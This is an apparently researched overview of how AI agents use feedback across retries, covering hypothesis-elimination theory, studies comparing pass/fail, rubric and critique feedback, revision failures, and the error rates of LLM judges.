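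Martinsson (2022), in *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback*, proved that for L steps with S options each, the minimum number of guesses that guarantees success grows in proportion to L × log S / log L + S. When there are as many options as steps, this is proportional to L, compared with L² for an agent that knows only the first wrong step. He also gives a lower limit based on how many bits each score can carry. A count of correct steps out of five has six possible values and carries at most 2.6 bits, so an agent needs at least seven guesses to be sure of finding a sequence that takes 16.6 bits to specify.

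A detailed score can therefore match or beat a vague critique. However, the scores in these puzzles are always correct, every step counts equally, and the agent can change one step without affecting the others. A judge's 7/10 for the heating report has none of these guarantees.

The gap is also smaller in ordinary use than in the table, because the table describes an agent that starts with no idea which options are likely. If an agent gets each of the five steps right 80% of the time, its chance of solving the problem is 0.8⁵, or 33%. It then needs about three independent attempts on average, so a critique can save far fewer attempts than the table's gap of 99,998.

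### From more information to better retries

The usual case for detailed feedback depends on several premises:

1. A critique or rubric contains more information about the task than a score does.
2. The feedback is true.
3. The agent can interpret it.
4. The agent's hypotheses include the truth.
5. Therefore, an agent that reads a critique or rubric will need fewer attempts.

A written critique can carry more information than a score, but whether it does depends on what the judge writes. An agent learns less from "This could be clearer" than from an accurate count of the criteria it met.

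More detailed feedback also contains more claims that could be false. If each of ten verdicts is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues' model allows errors that cancel out on average, but not a consistent mistake. If the judge of the heating report misreads the same source every time and objects to a correct gas price, the agent will become more confident in a false hypothesis as it reads more of the judge's comments.

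Xu and colleagues also cover the case where the true hypothesis receives a slightly higher average penalty than the best-fitting one. If the difference is at most Δ, their guarantee worsens by on the order of √Δ per attempt. Because of the square root, even a small Δ of 0.01 allows an extra loss on the order of 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Errors do even more harm to an agent that rules out options permanently. If the judge in the hidden-solution puzzle marks a correct step as wrong even once, such an agent discards the right option and never finds the solution.

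Even true feedback can be hard to interpret. Martinsson notes that working out a Mastermind code from an arbitrary list of guesses and answers is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. His own strategies avoid this by choosing guesses whose answers are easy to decode. Language models vary widely in how well they play Mastermind. *MastermindEval* (2025) counted a game as perfect if the model narrowed the possibilities to one code and then guessed it immediately. In the easiest version, GPT-4o managed this in 67% of games and o3-mini in 96%. In the hardest, GPT-4o's rate fell to 5%, while o3-mini's was still 89%. Both models received feedback under the same rules, but o3-mini used it much better. Newer models are stronger than either, but an agent's skill still limits how much it can learn from feedback.

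More detailed feedback can also make agents perform worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) replaced a generic warning with an explanation tailored to the agent's situation. This helped Qwen-3-8B slightly but made MiniMax-M2.1 substantially worse. The agent's own model wrote the explanations, so the added detail contained no outside knowledge. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models became more likely to repeat a failed command when the command and its error message were in their context.

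The premise about the agent's hypotheses is the hardest to check. If they are all false, eliminating the worst ones still leaves the agent with a false one, even if it fits better than the rest. An agent that believes the council cares only about costs might respond to a request for an opposing source by adding a critic's cost estimate. It would have followed the comment without learning that the council wants a fair hearing for the other side.

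In the formal model, feedback can only shrink the agent's set of hypotheses. In practice, text has an advantage over scores because a critique can also add a hypothesis the agent had never considered, while a lower score can only make the agent doubt the ones it has.

### HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues turned their model into an algorithm called HELiX. After each attempt, HELiX discards the hypotheses that fit the feedback poorly. If one attempt is the best choice under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX makes it. Otherwise, it makes the attempt with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts. This optimistic choice either earns the high reward or produces evidence against the hypothesis that predicted it.

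They prove a limit on the total reward that HELiX loses over T attempts compared with always making the best one. If d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of meaningfully different hypotheses, then, leaving out smaller factors, the loss grows no faster than

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero, and does so sooner when d is small. But a task with a large dimension can still be easy. If the feedback gives the best attempt but no information about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite, yet HELiX solves the task in one step.

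A language model can't list every hypothesis, so the practical version of HELiX approximates the algorithm. At each turn, the model proposes three hypotheses that fit the feedback so far and a move for each. It then scores each move from 0 to 1 under every hypothesis. If one move scores highest under all three, the software chooses it. Otherwise, the software chooses the move with the highest single score. Each move tends to score close to 1 under its own hypothesis, so ties are likely, and the software breaks them in favour of the model's earlier proposals.

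Xu and colleagues tested this version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two games. In Battleship, the agent had 20 shots to find and sink three ships on a hidden grid. After each shot, it learned whether it had hit a ship, and which kind, and saw a map of its hits and misses. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares, and each uncovered square showed how many mines were next to it. The researchers scored every move but did not show the agent the scores. Hitting a ship without sinking it, for example, earned half a point.

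HELiX earned more total reward in both Battleship and Minesweeper than a baseline in which the model proposed one hypothesis and one move per turn. The advantage was especially large in Minesweeper, where gathering information is essential. But HELiX used 4.0 times as many tokens as the baseline in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper. The extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain, because HELiX used even more tokens and did worse when it didn't check for a move that suits every hypothesis.

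Both agents received the same kind of feedback, so the experiment compares two ways of using it and doesn't show that text works better than scores. HELiX's advantage suggests that a model that only reads its feedback and picks a move doesn't use all the information in it.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether HELiX kept the true hypothesis among its candidates. They reviewed ten Battleship games by hand and found it there in about 96% of the steps. Battleship is a favourable case because the rules are fixed and the researchers could compare each hypothesis with the actual positions of the ships. For the heating report, nobody has a complete description of what the council wants, so the agent's hypotheses can't be checked in the same way.

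## Which feedback improves the next attempt

In theory, richer feedback reduces the number of attempts an agent needs if the feedback is accurate and the agent can use it. Yen and colleagues measured how much of this reduction real models achieve. They ran 16 models on seven sets of tasks, including programming, instruction following, medical questions and research reports. In most runs, an agent had up to five attempts at each task. After a failure, it received a pass/fail verdict, the judge's raw output (such as failed tests or rubric verdicts) or a critique written by a language model.

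The comparisons are between Pass@5, the success rate over five independent attempts, and Seq@5, the success rate over up to five attempts with feedback. No comparison covers all the models and tasks. Most use four to seven models and 30 to 45 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Critics with and without the rubric

The most informative comparison used 30 tasks from the CLBench benchmark that require reasoning with specialist knowledge. In one task, the agent reviews a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. Five models attempted each task under four conditions. Yen and colleagues then compared each agent's first attempt with the later attempt that met the most criteria. They measured criterion repair, the share of initially failed criteria that the later attempt passed, and regression, the share of initially passed criteria that it failed.

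| What the agent received after a failure | Criterion repair | Range across the five models | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% | 30.8–39.4% | 2.2% |
| Its earlier answers and a verdict of failure | 34.4% | 28.5–39.7% | 1.8% |
| A critique by a critic without the rubric | 36.8% | 26.0–44.0% | 2.9% |
| A critique by a critic with the rubric | 73.8% | 69.8–77.1% | 2.1% |

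Agents that received no feedback still fixed more than a third of their failures, because the best of several later attempts tends to beat the first. Feedback from critics who lacked the rubric barely increased that share.

Yen and colleagues give a confidence interval for only one of these differences. The repair rate was 2.1 percentage points lower with pass/fail feedback than with independent retries, with a 95% interval from 11.5 points lower to 5.8 points higher. They give no interval for the effect of the rubric, but the lowest repair rate with the rubric (69.8%) is almost 26 points above the highest rate in any other condition.

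The critics also differed in style. When Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 had the rubric, they critiqued their own work and wrote direct instructions, whereas critics without the rubric asked probing questions. For the other three models, critics asked questions with or without the rubric, so the comparison better isolates the rubric's effect. Access to the rubric raised the repair rate from 44.0% to 74.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 42.0% to 69.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 30.7% to 72.2% for Qwen3.6 Max.

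On these tasks, the critic's knowledge of the criteria mattered far more than whether it wrote prose. A critic that knew the criteria could double the repair rate just by asking the right questions, while a fluent critique from one that didn't know them was about as useful as no critique. The experiment doesn't show that prose is better than a list of failed criteria, because no agent in this comparison received the list.

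Agents can do well when their only feedback is a judge's verdict on each rubric item, with no written critique. Seven agents retried 30 instruction-following tasks with this feedback. Sonnet 4.6 ranked last when the agents made independent attempts but tied for first when they saw the verdicts. The verdicts also narrowed the gap between the best and worst agents from 33 points to 7.

An agent can repair most of its failed criteria and still fail a specialist task, because an answer passed only if it met every criterion. With the rubric-aware critic, Opus 4.7 repaired 77% of its failed criteria, but its success rate reached only 50%, compared with 7% for five independent attempts. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 13% to 30%. These success rates don't measure whether answers that meet a disclosed rubric are really better.

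### Why a bare verdict can be enough in programming

Pass/fail feedback raised success on the specialist tasks by an average of only one point across six models. In programming, its value depended heavily on the model. Yen and colleagues gave four models 45 problems from MBPP Pro and 40 from HumanEval Pro, which require a program to solve a simple problem and then use that solution to solve a harder one. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved within five attempts, averaged over three runs.

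| Model and benchmark | Independent | Pass/fail | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, MBPP Pro | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, HumanEval Pro | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MBPP Pro | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HumanEval Pro | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, MBPP Pro | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, HumanEval Pro | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, MBPP Pro | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |
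| Qwen3 Coder Flash, HumanEval Pro | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

A verdict with no explanation raised Sonnet's success rate by 17 points on MBPP Pro and 26 on HumanEval Pro, but changed DeepSeek's and Qwen's by at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues explain that Sonnet can work out why its code failed without being told. Finding the cause is easier in programming because the problem statement covers most of what a correct program must do, whereas a rubric can contain requirements that aren't in the task description.

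The test details helped every model, but they also gave the agent information it didn't have, namely the inputs and expected results of up to two failed tests. One strong model solved 36% of short problems in five independent attempts and 98% with these details, so it was probably missing requirements rather than skill. Yen and colleagues had already removed 15 of the 100 original problems because the tests called a function that the prompt never named, and they warn that other defects may remain. Ambiguous prompts could also explain some of Sonnet's gain from pass/fail feedback. Independent attempts tend to repeat the most natural reading of a prompt, while an agent that knows this reading failed can try another.

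An agent's gain from resampling poorly predicts its gain from feedback. Across 26 pairings of a model with a set of non-programming tasks, the correlation between the two gains was −0.08 (95% interval −0.47 to 0.31). This matters when choosing a model for a retry loop. In a simulation that compared models on ten trial problems from HumanEval Pro, the model with the best Pass@5 solved 71% of new problems when given test details, while the model with the best results in a three-attempt loop solved 97%. The interval for this difference is wide, from 7 to 45 percentage points.

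### When the failed attempt does more harm than the feedback does good

A retry loop usually shows the agent its failed attempt along with the feedback, and seeing that attempt can make the next one worse. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of the attempt from that of the feedback, using 378 short programming problems. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models, from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, had up to eight retries on each problem they failed. The table shows the percentage they eventually solved.

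| What the model saw before each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, plus an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 points lower when shown their failed programs, and replacing a bare notice of failure with real test output made no significant difference at any model size. When the models saw an earlier program, 33% to 68% of their retries were near-copies of it, compared with 2% to 14% when they saw only the problem. The drop in score was smaller for models with better first attempts. Verma infers that all three models stayed about equally close to their drafts, but the 7B model lost less because its drafts were closer to correct.

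The smallest model's solve rate was 6 percentage points lower when retries included test output than when they showed it only the problem. Retries with test output seem to add 12 points when compared with the model's first try, which solved 56.6% of the problems.

*Feedback That Backfires* traces the copying to the record of the failed attempt. Six small models wrote a command, saw it fail and then chose their next step. They repeated the failed command exactly on 19% of items, although none would have written it before the failure. Most of this effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error, so it came mainly from having the command in the context. The models could sometimes read the error message, but copying outweighed what they learned from it.

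All these models are small, and Verma's result doesn't hold for the stronger models in the Seq@K study. Even Qwen3 Coder Flash, the weakest of the four models that wrote code in that study, gained 13 to 22 points over independent retries when its feedback included details of the failed tests. But it resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%, and Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

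A model can read its feedback and still not act on it, as happened on one of the 15 problems that Yen and colleagues excluded from their scores. The prompt left out the function name, but the failed tests revealed it. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen resubmitted its first program twice. On its fourth attempt, it wrote that the prompt seemed to contain a copying error but kept the old name, and on its fifth it went back to the first program.

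Small models can improve their answers to mathematics problems by reworking them, but in one study written critiques contributed little to the gains. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models produce eight solutions to each problem, criticise and correct each one four times, and then take a majority vote. On a standard set of problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 79.0% for a vote among uncorrected solutions to 81.6%, and that of the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.4% to 58.0%. When the models reworked their solutions without written critiques, they still reached 80.4% and 55.6%. Reworking also took many more calls to the model than producing the eight solutions alone, so these figures don't show that it is better than using the same computation to produce new solutions.

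### How revisions fail

Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions from programming, instruction following and the specialist tasks with the feedback requests they were meant to address. The agent satisfied none of the requests in 186 revisions (22%), at least partly satisfied some in 289 (34%), and fully satisfied all of them in 367 (44%). People did not label the revisions. A second model put 80% of a sample in the same category, though the two models agreed less on the specialist tasks.

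Some agents changed the wrong part of their answers. In one task, GPT-5.2 played a side-job adviser that had to decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered and received feedback that it should have declined. In each revision, it repeated its argument that painting still mattered and changed only the job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions. Gemini 3 Flash got the same kind of feedback on this task, added a refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

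An agent can also come close to a criterion without meeting it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was playing a strength coach for women when a 20-year-old on a men's netball team asked for a training plan. The rubric required the agent to refuse and explicitly give the user's gender as the reason. In all five attempts, DeepSeek refused but gave the netball team as the reason.

Revisions that satisfied none of the requests almost never passed. Many that satisfied all of them still failed because they broke a criterion that the previous attempt had met. This happened most on the instruction-following and specialist tasks, where an answer has to meet many criteria at once. On the podcast review, GPT-5.2 failed four of the 18 criteria on its first attempt, then three, two and one on the next three attempts. Its fifth attempt fixed the remaining fault but failed because it suggested rewrites that the rubric prohibited.

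This is compatible with the regression rate of about 2% in the first table, because a revision can break any of the criteria an answer already meets. If an answer meets 17 criteria and each has an independent 2.1% chance of failing after a revision, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.979¹⁷, or about 30%. The 2% figure also counts only each agent's best later attempt, so it leaves out regressions in the others.

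Replacing old attempts with a summary, which might reduce copying, was followed by lower success on some tasks. Yen and colleagues compared 2,520 pairs of runs, one with the full history and one with a summary. With the summary, success changed by less than two points in programming and instruction following, but fell by 6.1 points on the specialist tasks, 7.2 on research reports and 14.4 on medical questions. They give no intervals, and the medical and specialist results come from two models each. One possible reason for the drop is that a summary can capture why a short program failed but loses the exact wording that satisfied the criteria in a long answer, so the agent has to meet those criteria again.

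### Feedback from a critic that has the answer

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents fix nearly all their mistakes when the critic has the correct answer, as they should if the critic's knowledge matters most. It tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on nine sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and wrote a critique of each wrong attempt. Software removed the final answer from the critique, and the agent could then try again, up to ten times.

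Informed critiques helped the models much more than being told only that an answer was wrong. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% with them, 26.7 points more than with pass/fail feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. The other two Llama models gained 27 and 33 points on AIME, and 7 and 13 on GPQA.

Still, most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by acting on all the sound feedback. The best models finished 15 to 25 points short of that on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. No model scored above 20% on an unfamiliar form of multiplication that treats ordinary-looking numbers as base 16.

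GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, so an agent that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Yet Maverick reached only about 86% with pass/fail feedback and ten retries. Jiang and colleagues found that models often stuck to one or two options even after the feedback had ruled them out.

Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. On four sets of problems, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the agent not following sound feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Two people checked samples of these labels and agreed with 96% of them. However, some of this apparent resistance to feedback may be due to missing knowledge. For example, a different model, Llama 4 Scout, named wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The critique hinted at another cereal without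 naming it, and Scout answered wheat again. It should have dropped the rejected answer, but the hint didn't identify the correct one.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how certain a model was. They sampled 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the estimated probability of each group. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0. Models with the lowest entropy fixed almost none of their initial errors, while those with the highest fixed 40% to 80%. But the prompt already included the feedback, so a model that kept giving the same wrong answer counted as certain. The measure therefore partly describes the resistance it is supposed to explain. Asking the models was no more useful. They said that they understood the feedback more than 95% of the time, including when they then failed to apply it.

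Software can force some of the change between attempts that feedback doesn't produce. Making the output more random in each round helped little by itself. Results improved when the software also drew 25 answers each time and discarded those the agent had already tried, though the models still stayed below their targets. Discarding repeats needs only a pass/fail verdict, and on multiple-choice questions it rules out options that have already failed, which the models didn't do themselves.

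### Research reports that improve once

Long reports are harder to revise without losing what is already right. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 research tasks to agents built on three models. Each task had an expert-written rubric with about 40 criteria on average. In one version, the agent simply reflected on its report and revised it. In the other, GPT-4.1 looked for patterns in the rubric verdicts and advised the agent on its research, for example to consult legislation instead of policy summaries. The advice wasn't supposed to repeat the rubric, so the agent had to find the missing facts itself.

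The table shows the score out of 100 and, in brackets, how many criteria the agents gained and lost across all 50 reports. The last column counts changes from the report before it, and the other two count changes from the first draft.

| Model | First draft | After self-reflection | After one round of advice | After two rounds of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.8 | 40.2 (174 gained, 112 lost) | 53.1 (393 gained, 126 lost) | 54.5 (237 gained, 211 lost) |
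| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 (158 gained, 145 lost) | 56.2 (374 gained, 166 lost) | 51.2 (219 gained, 281 lost) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 (199 gained, 198 lost) | 65.4 (301 gained, 166 lost) | 69.4 (197 gained, 123 lost) |

With self-reflection, two of the three agents stopped meeting almost as many criteria as they started meeting. One round of advice raised scores by 8 to 15 points, mainly because the agents met far more new criteria rather than because they lost fewer old ones. There was no control with independent retries, but these agents rewrite the whole report every time, so the self-reflection results give a rough idea of how much a report changes without guidance. The advice didn't cover presentation, and the number of presentation criteria met hardly changed.

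The second round was less successful. GPT-4.1 lost 5 points, GPT-4.1 mini gained about 1 and DeepSeek gained 4. By then, the agents had fewer criteria left to meet and could lose more of those they had already met. DeepSeek did best because it kept more of its previous report. It retained 54% of its citations, compared with 27% for GPT-4.1, and lost 9% of the criteria it had met, compared with 24%. DeepSeek also used much more computation.

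For both GPT models, the second round helped mostly on reports with low scores, so Sabharwal and colleagues conclude that another revision is worthwhile mainly when a report has a lot left to fix. Some of this pattern would appear even if revision had no effect, because a report that scores well partly by luck is likely to score lower next time.

Advice also doesn't help when the agent can't find the evidence it needs. In a financial analysis of the exchange operator CME Group, GPT-4.1 followed some of the advice to use quarterly filings but marked one essential figure as unavailable. The calculations that depended on that figure failed, and the rewrite also replaced a correct profit figure with a wrong one. The score fell from 14 to 10.

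More specific requests don't prevent this damage. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five research agents feedback about one missing criterion at a time. The agents fully met the requested criterion 90% to 94% of the time, but the revisions weakened their coverage of 24% to 39% of the criteria they had already addressed. At a rate of 30%, a report that covered 20 criteria would get worse on six of them while improving on one new one. As a result, four of the five agents covered less overall after the revision. Giving the agents detailed instructions didn't solve the problem, nor did using a separate agent to make the revisions.

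## How often scores, rubric verdicts and critiques are wrong

A judge's errors can be random or systematic. With random error, the judge's feedback on the same draft changes from one run to the next. With systematic error, or bias, the judge makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a judge evaluates one draft of the school heating report three times. The draft deserves 8/10, and all its citations are correct. The table shows how each kind of error might look.

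| Feedback | Random error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 7, 9, 8 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Verdict on the citations | Yes, no, yes | No, no, no |
| Critique | Objects to a different correct figure each time | Objects to the correct gas price each time |

If a judge's scores are off by b on average and vary around that average with standard deviation σ, the mean of k independent scores has an expected squared error of

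b² + σ²/k

Averaging more scores reduces the variance, σ²/k, but not the squared bias, b². Rerunning the judge lets us estimate only σ. To estimate b, we need to compare the scores with a trustworthy reference, such as expert ratings.

### Random error in scores

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small, older models rated two answers to each of 29 tasks from 1 to 10, with 50 ratings of every answer. The reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from consistent differences between answers rather than noise, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, 44.7% of the variance lay within questions. This is more than the noise share for either judge (42% and 23%), so it may include some differences between the judges or between the two answers.

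A single score had a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The margin for the difference between two scores is √2 times as large, or about ±1.7 points, so an agent whose score rises from 7 to 8 after one change can't tell whether the change helped.

Averaging reduces this noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k ratings when a single rating has reliability ρ:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

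For three ratings by GPT-4o-mini, the formula gives 1.74/2.16, or about 0.81. Ten ratings would bring it to 0.93. More ratings don't remove bias, however. A judge that always deducts a point for the correct gas price will do so in all ten ratings, and the formula will count the deduction as a real difference in quality.

Reliability also depends on how much the drafts differ in quality. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so real differences in quality could explain little of the variation in scores. The noise had a variance of about 0.36. If the true quality of the drafts varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would give a reliability of 4/4.36, or 0.92. The noise might be greater for middling drafts, though, because scores near 10 have little room to vary.

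Developers can make a judge more consistent by setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0. When Yagubyan's judges had to pick the better of two answers, they departed from their usual choice 13–14% of the time at the default temperature. At temperature 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But a judge that usually makes the wrong choice may make it every time at temperature 0.

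Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed its usual choice in 5 of 20 cases. Some errors that look consistent under one prompt therefore vary randomly with the wording, and averaging over several wordings could reduce them. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a judge with typos, extra line breaks and synonyms in its prompt before comparing its ratings with people's.

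### Consistent judges that are wrong

Newer judges are much more consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models, including leading ones from spring 2026, on choosing the better of two answers, with the temperature set to 0 and extended reasoning turned off. The table shows five of the 21. Position bias is how often a judge chose the answer in the position it favoured, where 50% means no bias. The last column covers difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

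| Judge | Consistency across reruns (1 = perfect) | Chose its favoured position | Chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 53.8% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 50.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 58.3% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 62.5% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 69.2% | 64.5% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of these judges and also the least accurate. Rerunning it would reveal almost none of its errors, though swapping the order of the answers would reveal some. Length bias, another well-known problem, has nearly disappeared in this kind of test. The correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges.

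Numerical scores can be just as repeatable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs at temperature 0. Its agreement with a second judge was much lower (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement), so at least one of the two must have made consistent errors. Neither study tested the best models of late 2026.

### Errors in rubric verdicts

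*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measured errors on individual criteria using short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten points, and each answer was constructed from a known set of points, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 answers in a usable format and got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points (95% interval 5.5–15.5%) but rejected only 0.1% of those present. In one case, it credited an answer with explaining a refrigerator's expansion valve, although the answer never mentioned a valve.

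Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five could remove more than a quarter of the errors. This concentration suggests bias, but Zhu ran the judge only once on each answer, so it's unclear which errors would recur. The answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, so the error rate would probably be higher on ordinary drafts.

Zhu shows that KR-20, a common shortcut that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, fails to detect such errors. KR-20 was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires comparing its verdicts with correct ones, at least for a sample of drafts.

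Small error rates add up over a long checklist. If a draft fails three criteria and the judge has a 10.4% chance of wrongly passing each one, it will catch all three only 72% of the time. The risk also grows with each retry. If the agent leaves a fault in place for five rounds and the judge's errors are random, the judge has a 42% chance of passing it at least once. A biased judge would tend to pass the fault in every round or in none.

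False rejections add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly fails each of ten criteria 5% of the time, independently of the others, sends back 40% of faultless drafts. With 30 criteria, it sends back 79%. The judge could check each criterion three times and take the majority verdict. If its errors are random, this cuts the false rejection rate per criterion from 5% to 0.7%, and the share of faultless drafts sent back under ten criteria from 40% to 7%.

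Voting doesn't help if the errors come from bias. Suppose that nine of the ten criteria work perfectly and one is so badly worded that the judge always fails the same half of good drafts on it. The false rejection rate averaged across the criteria is still 5%, but the judge sends back 50% of good drafts no matter how many times it votes. Rewriting that criterion would fix the problem.

Zhu's judge was lenient, and other judges often are too. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were wrong answers they accepted. But some checkers can also be too strict. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), standard checking methods repeatedly accepted the same invalid proofs and also raised pedantic objections to valid ones.

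False alarms can make up a large share of the faults a judge reports. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 faults that an automatic checker reported in answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 were real and 235 were the checker's mistakes. Most of the others came from conflicts between sources or between versions of the guidelines. Repeated objections deserve more trust, but many were still wrong. Items the checker flagged in all four arms of the experiment were real faults 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items it flagged in only one.

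### False objections and missed faults in critiques

The best evidence on critiques comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The scientists rated 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, 83.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 81.9% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The figure was 92.3% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79.1% for the worst. Some of these ratings are debatable, since two scientists who assessed the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time.

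At GPT-5.2's error rate, a critique with five independent criticisms has a 48% chance of being entirely correct. Such a critique isn't necessarily worse than a human review, because the scientists rated GPT-5.2's correct criticisms as more important on average than those of the best human reviewer.

Many of the incorrect criticisms were errors of judgement, such as exaggerating a minor problem. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used data from this study and two others to count comments that misstated what a paper said. Only 2.5% of comments on natural-science papers and 4.8% of those on language-processing papers did so. These figures include comments by people, who may misstate papers more often than models do. *Sem-Detect* (2026) found an average of 0.32 false claims per human review and 0.03 to 0.17 per AI review, possibly because the models' comments were more cautious and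 superficial.

Critics also miss real faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of them, and the worst found 30. In programming, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the top five findings from Claude Opus 4.6 covered 47.7% of known bugs, while those from Claude Opus 5 a few months later covered 71.9%.

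In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that code reviewers asked to find every problem produced many spurious findings along with the real ones. Litvak's study didn't check whether its reviewers' other comments were correct, so we can't tell how many of those were spurious.

### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

A critique can correctly reject a draft but blame the wrong thing, and an agent that receives it may then change something that was correct. A study that counts only correct verdicts would miss this kind of error. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a correct answer and one with a planted error, then explain their choice. When the judges chose correctly on a set of difficult pairs, the share of explanations that identified the planted error ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku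 4.5. The samples were small, with a 95% interval of 11–78% for Gemini, and the model that graded the explanations was sometimes too strict.

A convincing explanation isn't much evidence that the verdict is right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges that rejected correct answers typically reasoned their way to the wrong verdict, for example by deriving a slightly wrong rule for a puzzle. Human annotators in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that explanations matched their verdicts about as well when the verdicts were wrong as when they were right. By contrast, in preliminary tests for *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote reasoning that disagreed with its score, although Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

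### Averaging critiques and checking them

Three scores of 7, 9 and 8 can be averaged, but to combine three written critiques, someone has to decide which comments make the same point and which to keep. Suppose three independent critics each notice a certain real fault 60% of the time and each raise a certain false objection 15% of the time.

| Rule for combining three critiques | Keeps the real fault | Keeps the false objection |
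|---|---|---|
| Use one critique | 60% | 15% |
| Keep every comment | 94% | 39% |
| Keep comments that at least two critics make | 65% | 6% |

When several critics review the same work, keeping all their comments finds more faults but also lets in more false objections. Keeping only the comments that two critics agree on removes most of the false objections but finds few additional faults. Averaging scores reduces errors in both directions.

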